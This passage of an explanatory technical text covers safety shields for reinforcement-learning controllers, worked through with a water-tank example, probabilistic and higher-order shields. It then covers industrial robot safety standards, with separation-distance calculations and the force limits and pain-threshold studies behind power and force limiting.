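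Engineers write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "not" and "if". The operator G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step". The rule that the tank never runs dry is G(level > 0). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X closed) → X X closed).

Whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed at the step after that. A matching rule covers opening.

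The method works for *safety* rules, such as "the tank never overflows", whose violations always show after finitely many steps. "The tank is full at some point" is not a safety rule, because a tank that has never been full might still fill up later.

A standard algorithm turns the rules into an *automaton*, a set of states with arrows between them that records what has happened so far. The valve rules need four states, because the valve is either open or closed, and its setting is either new, so the controller must keep it for another second, or old enough to change. A forbidden switch leads to an error state.

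### Solving the tank by hand

A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the environment can respond to each action. For the tank, it contains the possible changes in water level. It leaves out anything the rule doesn't depend on, such as the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover. Combining the two automata gives 7 × 4 = 28 states for the small tank, plus the error states. The paper's tank holds 100 litres and has a three-second rule, which gives 602 states.

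The program treats the combined automaton as a game. The controller picks a valve setting, and the environment picks any change in level that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches an error state. The program works backwards to find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller can always win. It marks the error states as lost, then marks any state in which every action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark.

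In the small tank, this adds three lost states. If the controller has just opened the valve and the level is 6 or 7 litres, another second of inflow could make the tank overflow. If it has just closed the valve at 1 litre, another second could empty the tank. Every other state has an action that avoids these three, so the other 25 states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in that region. When the valve is free to switch, it allows the following:

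| Level (litres) | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Stay open |
| 2 | Open or stay closed | Stay open |
| 3 | Open or stay closed | Close or stay open |
| 4–5 | Stay closed | Close or stay open |
| 6–7 | Stay closed | Close |

Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 4 litres. Opening the valve breaks no rule immediately or a second later, when the level is at most 6 litres. But the valve must then stay open for another second, which could bring the level to 8 litres. Closing it early would break the valve rule instead. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 4 litres, two seconds before any overflow could happen. By the same reasoning, the shield for the 100-litre tank forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4 litres.

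Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation if the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the abstraction permits some environment in which a violation could follow no matter what the learner did next.

### The same calculation as reachability

A shield is the least-restrictive reachability filter for a finite system. Let x be a state of the game, u the controller's action and d the environment's response. Set the margin g(x) to −1 in the error states and to +1 in all others. Once the values in the Isaacs recursion from the section on reachability stop changing, V(x) is −1 in exactly the lost states. The winning region is the set where V(x) ≥ 0, which is the largest safe set. The shield allows an action u if min_d V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0, which is the same test that the switching filter applies.

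The shield's calculation has no interpolation error, because the game has finitely many states. But its values show only whether the controller can win, as in Isaacs's games of kind, so a barrier filter could not use them to slow the approach gradually. The game's state also includes the automaton's memory, such as whether the valve setting is new, so a shield can enforce rules about sequences of events as well as forbidden states. An engineer could do the same in a reachability calculation by adding a timer to the state.

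*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a program that computes safe actions from data by backward recursion and uses them as a shield around any learning algorithm. The program enlarges the shield only after a check on separate data. Model predictive shielding simulates a fallback policy at run time instead of solving a game in advance.

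### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision, while a *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. Both use the same winning region. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note that a preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can restrict itself to the listed actions. A post-posed shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

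Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit several actions ranked by preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the learner can update its estimates for all the rejected actions in the same step. The rejected actions can receive either a penalty or the reward that the safe action earned. In both cases, the shield must stay in place after training.

As with a perfect filter, learning converges if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield always chooses replacement actions in the same way. In the tank example, the learner must therefore know whether the valve setting is new.

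### Four simulated tests

In the first test, a robot on a grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order while avoiding walls. On a 9 × 9 grid, it could also spend at most two consecutive steps on a bomb. On a 15 × 9 grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Shielded robots broke no rules and tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

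In the second test, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The third test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The rules also forbade surfacing without a rescued diver while there was enough oxygen. The learner received only the screen image, but the shield used the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. In the last test, two learning algorithms had to minimise the energy use of the 100-litre tank. Both found the best policy even without a shield, but they found it much sooner with one.

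The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. But these problems were small, and the grid models were exact, so the tests provide little evidence about shields with incomplete abstractions.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

A classical shield removes an action even if the chance that it leads to a violation is one in a million. In some environments this leaves few useful actions, and in others no policy is perfectly safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compute a risk r(s, a) for each action a in state s. This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

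δ · r(s, a) ≤ min_b r(s, b),

where the right-hand side is the risk of the safest action. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, δ = 0.5 allows risks of up to 2% and δ = 0.1 allows up to 10%.

They tested this shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, looking ten moves ahead. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it scored higher with the shield but never won, because looking ten moves ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding it.

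Pranger and Könighofer instead use a fixed threshold, such as a 5% risk within the next 15 steps. If no action meets it, the shield allows the least risky ones. Neither method limits the total risk, because r assumes the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action. An agent that keeps taking actions with a 1% risk stays below a 5% threshold, but after 100 such actions the chance of a violation is about 63%.

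Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in some environments no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can take a safe path or one that always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that crashes only on the left is acceptable, as is one that crashes only on the right, but a policy that crashes on both sides is not. If the robot is on the left and chooses the fatal path, the shield cannot determine whether the policy is acceptable, because it has no information about what the robot would have done on the right.

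Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that respect the limit but block some safe policies. Their program goes through recorded choices and allows each one only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. They tried this on a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignored safety and had a 24% chance of failure without a shield:

| Permitted chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Share of the controller's choices allowed |
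|---|---|---|
| 0% (classical shield) | 0% | 21% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 66% |

Allowing a few percentage points of risk gave this controller little extra freedom. A variant of Jansen's shield was almost as strict as the classical one at the two lower risk limits. At the 20% limit, it allowed every choice, and the chance of failure was again 24%.

A shield can avoid blocking safe policies if it has more information about what the policy plans to do. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the shield keeps a budget of remaining risk, and the policy must divide this budget among the possible next states with each action. The robot's policy could assign a risk of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. It could then take no risk on the right. This information allows the shield to permit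 every safe policy.

### Rules about speed, acceleration and jerk

Classical shields apply their rules to individual states, so an engineer who wants to limit a vehicle's speed must add speed to the model by hand. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) derives speed and similar quantities from recent positions. If a cart is at 0, 2, 5 and 9 metres in successive seconds, its speeds are 2, 3 and 4 m/s, its acceleration is 1 m/s², and its *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, is zero. Checking a speed limit requires two successive positions, an acceleration limit three and a jerk limit four.

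The shield needs to remember only the last k positions to enforce a rule on k + 1 successive positions, because each possible next position completes the sequence. Cano and colleagues prove that some rules require at least this much memory.

They also speed up the calculation by solving the rules in order. The program first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall. For the speed rule, it considers only pairs of positions that end in one of these, and for the acceleration rule, only triples that end in an acceptable pair. For a simulated car on a 540 × 120 grid, this removed about 90% of the candidates, and the calculation took 24 seconds. Without this filtering, the program did not finish within a minute. When the lower-order rules removed nothing, the extra steps sometimes made the calculation slightly slower. In simulated drives, shields with higher-order rules kept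 the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, but the car took longer to arrive.

### Incomplete models and too many states

The guarantee fails if the environment behaves in a way the abstraction leaves out. If the level in the small tank can rise by 3 litres a second instead of 2, the shield still allows the controller to open the valve when the tank holds 3 litres, and the tank can overflow two seconds later. Alshiekh's construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield no longer blocks anything after the first such behaviour.

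Widening the abstraction has the same drawback as widening a disturbance bound. If the engineer allowed for a rise of 4 litres a second, opening the valve would never be safe, because two seconds could add 8 litres. Keeping it closed could eventually empty the tank, so the winning region would contain no states.

Data can help with part of this problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each transition probability from samples and assume the worst values within it. The resulting shield is safe with high confidence and becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its probabilities while the agent learns, but the engineer must still know in advance which states and transitions are possible.

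The number of states is the other main limit, because each added object or rule can multiply it. Two of the 602-state tanks on a shared pump would have about 360,000 combined states, and three would have about 220 million. Jansen and colleagues reduced one Pac-Man model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by leaving out the dots that Pac-Man eats, which affect the score but not safety. They also analysed each ghost separately and ignored those too far away to matter within ten moves. The largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core.

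Pranger and Könighofer have automated shield computation for standard reinforcement-learning software and describe building the model as the main remaining obstacle. Their software generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds. For a robot that moves continuously, an engineer must first divide its positions and speeds into finitely many cells, which brings back the curse of dimensionality.

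## Keeping a robot far enough from people

The filters in the previous sections protect a robot only while its sensors, software and brakes work, and any of these may fail in a machine that works beside people for years. The standards for industrial robots therefore cover how reliable the protective equipment must be as well as what it must do. They include a safety filter called speed and separation monitoring, which is simple enough to check with a calculator and stops the robot before a person can reach it.

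### From fences to shared space

Industrial robots entered factories in the 1960s. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview by the US standards institute ANSI, one of the first was the Unimate at a General Motors die-casting plant, an arm designed to handle parts of up to 500 pounds. Factories usually fenced off such machines and fitted a switch that stopped the robot when someone opened the gate.

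The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces it to 2006, when its first part appeared. In 2011, ISO revised that part and added a second one on installing robots in a workplace. The 2011 edition already defined speed and separation monitoring but gave little detail on working close to a robot. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, added that detail in 2016. In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts, which include much of the specification.

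The 2025 edition describes three ways for people and a moving robot to share a space. In *hand-guided control*, a person leads the robot by hand. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot keeps enough distance from people to stop before contact. In *power and force limiting*, contact may happen, but the robot must not press or strike hard enough to injure anyone. The 2011 edition also had a *monitored stop*, in which the robot stands still while a person is in its space and safety equipment checks that it does not move. The 2025 edition has a similar function called monitored standstill.

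### What the 2025 edition changed

The new edition drops the idea of a collaborative robot and defines a *collaborative application* instead. Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole installation, not just the robot. A light, slow arm may be harmless with an empty gripper but dangerous when it holds a knife.

Robots now fall into two classes. Class I contains arms that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg bag) and move no faster than 250 mm/s. All others belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements for safety equipment.

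The standard's cybersecurity requirements are also new. The manufacturer must assess whether an attack could make the robot dangerous and, if so, add safeguards such as user authentication and encrypted communication. An intruder who raised the robot's speed limit unnoticed would defeat any protection that relied on that limit. The standard covers ways to verify safety settings too, such as checksums, which reveal unintended changes.

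Part 1 of the standard applies to the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 mainly to the *integrator*, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, sensors and other machines. The manufacturer must document the reliability and response time of each safety function, because the integrator needs these figures to design the installation. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) does not cover household robots, medical robots or service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes hazards from the driving of an arm's mobile base, so the cart from the earlier sections would need other standards.

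### Legal force in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive sets general safety requirements, and manufacturers can choose how to meet them. ISO standards are not laws, but if a manufacturer follows a *harmonised* standard, which the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition to the list on 7 September 2026.

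A copyright dispute had held up the listing, according to *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal*, an article by the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards. ISO, which sells its standards, objected in court to free access, and the European standards bodies stopped submitting new ISO-based standards for listing. Submissions resumed in October 2025 after ISO and the Commission reached an agreement. Manufacturers may still use other solutions, but the law requires them to take the state of the art into account.

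The new listing is valid for less than five months, because the Commission's list expires when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two laws. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) report that a review of about 670 standards for use under the Regulation was almost complete in April. The Commission may restrict a listing if the standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. The Regulation, as adopted in 2023, also requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, which could affect filters that continue to learn after installation.

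The United States has no comparable system. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, states on its web page *Robotics* that it has no specific standards for the robotics industry. Employers must follow its general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting off their energy supply during maintenance. A general duty clause in federal law also requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. As the trade magazine Control Design explains, OSHA can cite an employer only under an applicable standard or this clause. The agency's technical manual refers to the ISO robot standards, so they can serve as guidance even though OSHA does not enforce them directly.

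### When the protective equipment fails

Suppose a scanner detects a person approaching a robot, but the switch that should cut power to the motors has jammed. The robot keeps moving even though the scanner and the distance calculation worked correctly. *Functional safety* deals with such failures. Engineers treat each protective measure as a *safety function*, a chain from the sensor through the control logic to the brakes, and rate how reliably the whole chain works.

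In speed and separation monitoring, the most important safety function is the *protective stop*, which halts the robot automatically when a protective device detects danger. An emergency stop instead requires someone to press a button. Engineers often build the protective stop with two channels, so that either can halt the robot if the other fails. Under ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety of machine controls, a design is *category 3* if no single fault can disable the safety function and the system detects such faults where reasonably practicable.

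The same standard grades safety functions by *performance level*, from a (the lowest) to e. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to protect anyone, though an injury can happen only if a person is in the way. On average, such failures must occur less than once in 100,000 hours at level b and less than once in a million hours at level d. For a company with 1,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year, level d allows up to about two dangerous failures a year for each type of safety function. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses *safety integrity levels*, and robot standards treat its level 2 as an alternative to performance level d.

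The 2011 edition required level d and category 3 for robot safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the new Part 2 instead suggests a default level for each function, such as d for the protective stop and c for the emergency stop. An integrator can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. For Class I robots, level b is usually enough.

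The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop because it is a backup for when someone notices a danger, whereas a protective stop has to work every time a person comes too close.

A protective stop with a high performance level is very reliable, but it will still come too late if the engineer set the trigger distance too short.

### Calculating the protective distance

ISO/TS 15066 gives an equation for the smallest distance at which the robot may still be moving normally. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, analyse it in detail. The *protective separation distance* is

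S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and begin braking, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The terms then have the following values, with the last three chosen for illustration:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
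| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.04 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.05 m |

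The system must therefore trigger a protective stop when the measured distance falls to 1.05 m. By the time the robot stops, the person may have moved 64 cm closer and the robot 25 cm. The remaining 16 cm covers late detection and measurement errors. The person's movement accounts for about 60% of the total because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes.

The assumed walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. It uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a hand reaching towards a nearby hazard. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) uses 2 m/s as the worst case for the whole person. At that speed, the example distance rises to 1.21 m.

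Neither figure covers someone who runs. If a person ran at 3 m/s towards the robot in the example, the robot would still be moving at about 0.4 m/s on contact, even if the sensors had measured every position perfectly.

### A reachability calculation by hand

The equation serves the same purpose as the reachability calculations in earlier sections. The state is the robot's speed and its distance from the person. The disturbance is the person's movement, bounded at 1.6 m/s, and the fallback policy is the protective stop. The engineer calculates how close the robot and the person could get by the time the robot has stopped, as in model predictive shielding with forward reachable sets. The monitor then only has to compare the measured distance with S_p.

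If the robot brakes at a constant rate a from speed v_r, its stopping time is v_r/a and its stopping distance is v_r²/2a. For a person who walks at speed v_h and a reaction time of T_r, the equation becomes

S_p = v_h(T_r + v_r/a) + v_r T_r + v_r²/2a + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Only the term v_r²/2a remains if the person stands still, the system reacts instantly and the sensors are perfect. With the cart's braking rate of 2 m/s², this is v²/4, the stopping distance from the first section.

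The failure set contains only contacts with a *moving* robot. If touching a stationary robot also counted as a failure, no state would be safe when the person can walk anywhere, just as a pursuer in Isaacs's pursuit game always catches an evader that stands still. The standard's method works because the robot only has to stop before the person arrives.

This hand calculation gives a smaller safe set than a full reachability analysis would. It assumes the robot is heading straight towards the person, even when the robot is moving sideways or away. It also treats stopping as the only defence, although an arm could sometimes retreat. But the engineer needs no grid and no model of what the robot is doing.

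### NIST's tests

In 2011, Szabo and colleagues tested an early version of the equation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was helping to write ISO/TS 15066. Their version combined the last three terms into one allowance for the size and position of the person and the robot. Two laser scanners, about 40 cm above the floor and 5 m apart, tracked people by their legs. The robot hung from an overhead rail, and the software represented it as four circles around the tool, forearm, elbow and base.

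To measure the delays, the researchers first ran the robot past a light-beam sensor that responded in 0.3 milliseconds and recorded where the robot stopped at various speeds. The distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. They fitted a curve to the results and found that the robot took 0.113 seconds to react and then braked at 5 m/s². They repeated the tests with the laser scanners and found that detection took a further 0.251 seconds. They used a total delay of 0.41 seconds in the safety tests.

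For those tests, the robot moved back and forth over about 2 m while the researchers pushed a mannequin towards it on a rolling platform. Infrared cameras independently measured both positions. The system failed if the robot was still moving when its gripper came within 1.15 m of the mannequin's centre. This limit allowed 0.9 m for the person and 0.25 m for the robot.

In the first trial, the robot moved at 0.5 m/s and the system assumed a walking speed of 2 m/s. Szabo and colleagues calculated a distance of

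2 × (0.41 + 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.025 + 0.9 = 2.15 m.

This sum leaves out the 0.25 m for the robot, which would have raised it to 2.40 m. The robot still stopped in time in all four approaches.

In further trials, the system used the measured speeds of the mannequin and the robot instead of assuming a fixed walking speed. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it was still moving when it reached the limit. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position could explain this. If the software also left out the 0.25 m, that could have contributed. The robot covers 1.22 m while reacting and braking at 2 m/s, compared with 0.23 m at 0.5 m/s, so an error in any of the delays has a larger effect at the higher speed.

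The tests showed that the method could work, but they used only a mannequin on wheels, and the system had no safety certification. One person could also block the scanners' view of another. The researchers had written software to detect these hidden regions but had not yet connected it to the controller. The system also ignored places occupied by fixed objects, so if someone moved an object without updating the system, a person could enter undetected through the space where it had stood.

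### Floor space and productivity

In the worked example, the person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 cm to the protective distance. The table shows the effect of replacing the example's reaction time with NIST's, assuming the robot always brakes at the same rate and the other allowances stay at 0.16 m.

| Robot speed | S_p with a 0.1 s reaction time | S_p with a 0.41 s reaction time |
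|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.47 m | 1.05 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.30 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.05 m | 1.86 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.08 m | 3.20 m |

At 1 m/s, the longer delay roughly triples the area of the circle that people must stay out of, from 3.5 to 10.8 square metres, before allowing for the size of the robot. Szabo and colleagues did not try to shorten the delays in their data links, and they note that the delays were too long for real applications.

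Each centimetre of position error adds a centimetre to the required distance. The allowance for body parts that the sensor misses can be much larger than in the example. A scanner at shin height detects a person's legs but not an outstretched arm, so the distance must include the arm's length.

The robot's stopping time and distance also depend on its load and how far the arm is extended. An integrator who does not know these values for a particular movement must assume the worst case. The 2025 edition introduces safety functions that limit the stopping time or distance, so the integrator can rely on a fixed value. For robots without these functions, Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers must provide measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension.

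Slowing down is often better than stopping. In the example, a robot that slows from 1 to 0.5 m/s as someone approaches can keep working until the person is 65 cm away. The draft specification that Szabo and colleagues used allowed only a stop, but they tried a slower mode as well. They found it useful because the change in speed also shows people that the system has detected them.

The draft also did not account for the direction of movement, so when a person walked away, the robot stayed still until the distance exceeded the minimum again. Older robots lost even more time because someone had to press a button after every protective stop, whereas NIST's system restarted the robot automatically.

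Measuring a person's speed instead of assuming 1.6 m/s saves space but weakens the guarantee. If the person in the example stands still, S_h is zero and the required distance shrinks to 0.41 m. A person standing half a metre from the arm could then step forward and reach it before it stopped. The system recalculates the distance once it measures the movement, but the person may already be too close by then. To keep the worst-case guarantee, the system would also have to allow for how quickly a person can start walking.

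Even with a fast sensor and a robot speed of only 0.25 m/s, people must stay almost half a metre away while the robot moves. This works when a worker occasionally brings a box of parts to the robot. If the worker and the robot assembled the same part, the robot would spend most of its time stopped, so the integrator would have to use a method that permits contact.

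## Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting permits contact, so an engineer starts with the largest force that a part of the body should have to bear and calculates how fast the robot may move near it. For a typical robot arm and a worker's hand, the speed limit is between 0.13 and 1.35 m/s, depending on whether the hand can move out of the way.

### Clamping and free impact

If a robot arm descends onto a worker's hand lying on a table, the hand cannot move away, and the arm squeezes it for as long as it keeps pushing. A hand in the air is knocked aside, and the force soon fades. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a study of impacts on the upper arm and thigh, the force peaked after about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds.

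ISO/TS 15066 calls clamping *quasi-static* contact and free impact *transient* contact. People tolerate a brief force better than a lasting one, so the specification allows about twice as much force in a free impact. For the back of the hand, the limits are 140 newtons (the weight of a 14 kg bag) in clamping and 280 newtons in a free impact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the specification allows no such increase for the skull, forehead and face.

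The specification also limits pressure, because an edge hurts more than a flat surface at the same force. Where pressure is the stricter limit, a tool with twice the contact area may move twice as fast.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The calculation treats the robot as a single mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with force F = kx and stores energy ½kx². At the force limit F, the tissue therefore stores

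E_max = F²/(2k).

For the hand, the specification sets the stiffness k at 75 N/mm. At that stiffness, a force of 140 N compresses the tissue by 1.9 mm, which stores 0.13 joules of energy.

The next step is to find how much of the robot's energy goes into the tissue. Suppose the robot hits a resting body part at speed v. The tissue keeps compressing until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is

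½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)(m_R v/(m_R + m_H))² = ½μv²,

where μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H) is the *reduced mass*. The lost energy is now in the tissue, so it must not exceed E_max. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives the speed limit:

v_max = F/√(μk).

If the person is moving too, v is the speed at which the two approach each other.

A free hand counts as 0.6 kg. If the robot's mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass is 0.58 kg, and 4% of the robot's energy goes into the tissue. The rest remains as motion of the robot and hand. A clamped hand cannot move, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 15 kg, and the tissue absorbs all the energy.

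| | Clamped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | 140 N | 280 N |
| Reduced mass | 15 kg | 0.58 kg |
| Energy the tissue may store | 0.13 J | 0.52 J |
| Speed limit | 0.13 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

The free hand's higher force limit doubles the permitted speed, and its ability to recoil multiplies it by another five.

Zanella and colleagues show that the formula's limit does not depend on rebound, which begins only after the tissue has reached its greatest compression. This counters the objection of some researchers that the formula is too cautious because ISO/TS 15066 derives it for a collision without rebound (e.g. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*).

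### Which masses to use

The specification estimates the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus its load. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, put the moving parts of a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, at about 30 kg, which gives the 15 kg used above. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper about the specification of that name, used a robot mass of 10.87 kg for the same model. For a hand that cannot recoil and a limit of 280 N, the formula gives 0.31 m/s with that mass, compared with 0.26 m/s at 15 kg. The speeds they report are 8 to 10% lower than their inputs imply.

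The mass of the body part matters even more. The specification counts a forearm as 2 kg, although it weighs about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the whole body's weight, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil. In a later study of free impacts, Svarny's group replaced the hand's 0.6 kg with 5.3 kg, the mass of their sliding test device, which lowers the formula's speed limit for the 15 kg robot from 1.35 m/s to about 0.52 m/s. Published speed limits are therefore comparable only if they assume the same masses.

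### Where the force limits come from

One of the main sources is a University of Mainz study, finished in 2014 and funded by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and steadily increased the force until it began to hurt. The median threshold was 15 N on the chewing muscle and 58 N on the pad of the index finger, where the middle 80% of people had thresholds between 35 and 102 N. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference.

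The probe left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, which suggests that people usually feel pain well before a clamping force injures them. DGUV cautions that the results do not automatically apply to people who are ill.

ISO/TS 15066 based its pressure limits for clamping on the study, setting them at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. These limits make injury unlikely, but three-quarters of the people tested would have felt at least slight pain at those pressures.

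Many of the other values, including the force limits for blunt contact, came from a survey of earlier literature. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody had verified these limits or the specification's stiffness values in experiments with people.

### The Magdeburg experiments

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in Magdeburg tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, aiming to replace the unverified limits. For clamping, a hand-cranked device pressed a probe into the skin at 1 mm per second, and the participant released it when the pressure became slightly painful. For impacts, a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the participant, a little faster each time, until a blow hurt. Each method used a square metal probe with rounded edges and a soft round one. Physicians ruled out tests on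 the neck muscle because an impact might have damaged nearby nerves.

Behrens and Zimmermann list the resulting force limits for free impact, again at the 75th percentile. For the back of the hand, the new limit is 250 N, close to the specification's 280 N. The specification allows 420 N for the back and shoulders, far more than the new limits of 200 N for the lower back and 110 N for the shoulder joint.

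The experiments also cast doubt on the rule that allows a free impact twice the force of clamping. With the soft probe, the ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit ranged from about 1.2 at the shoulder muscle to 2.6 at the fingertip, and it was below two in most places.

Men had higher pain thresholds than women at many places on the trunk, arms and legs, especially at the breastbone, but the researchers found no clear difference on the head or fingers. They calculated their limits for a workforce that was 70% male, which gave a clamping limit of 80 N at the breastbone. According to their statistical model, about nine in ten women and six in ten men would feel pain at that force, so a single limit for everyone protects women less well.

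New force limits would also require new stiffness values. Behrens and Zimmermann found a stiffness of 48 N/mm for the back of the hand, compared with 75 N/mm in the specification. Softer tissue absorbs more energy at the same force, so the speed limit for a free hand would rise from 1.35 to about 1.5 m/s despite the lower force limit. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining the new force limits with the old stiffness would give wrong test results.

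The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted none of these changes. According to Zanella and colleagues, an annex to Part 2 repeats the 2016 limits and formulas unchanged. The 2016 specification had described its values as based on limited data and open to revision.

A 2024 study of impacts on the upper arm and thigh tested a wedge and a cylinder on 37 men aged 19 to 32. The wedge typically caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder, so the researchers doubt that one force limit for each body part can cover robots of different shapes.

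### Comparing the formula with real collisions

Svarny and colleagues tested the speed formula by driving two robots down onto a force gauge 934 times. The gauge was fixed to a table and had the stiffness the specification assigns to a hand. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% depending on where in the robot's reach the collision happened.

At 0.3 m/s, the formula predicts 318 N for the UR10e at every position. A model that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives about 210 N when the arm is stretched out and high up, but more than 500 N when it is low and near the base. The formula overestimates the force in some positions and dangerously underestimates it in others because it uses one fixed mass for the robot, whereas the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's pose and direction of movement.

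How the robot reacts to contact also matters. The UR10e bounced off the gauge without clamping it. Svarny and colleagues argue that the higher limit of 280 N could then apply, which would permit a speed of 0.36 m/s at a position 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up, almost three times the formula's 0.13 m/s. The other robot, a KUKA arm, stayed in contact and oscillated. The researchers do not expect their measurements to apply to other robots or directions of movement.

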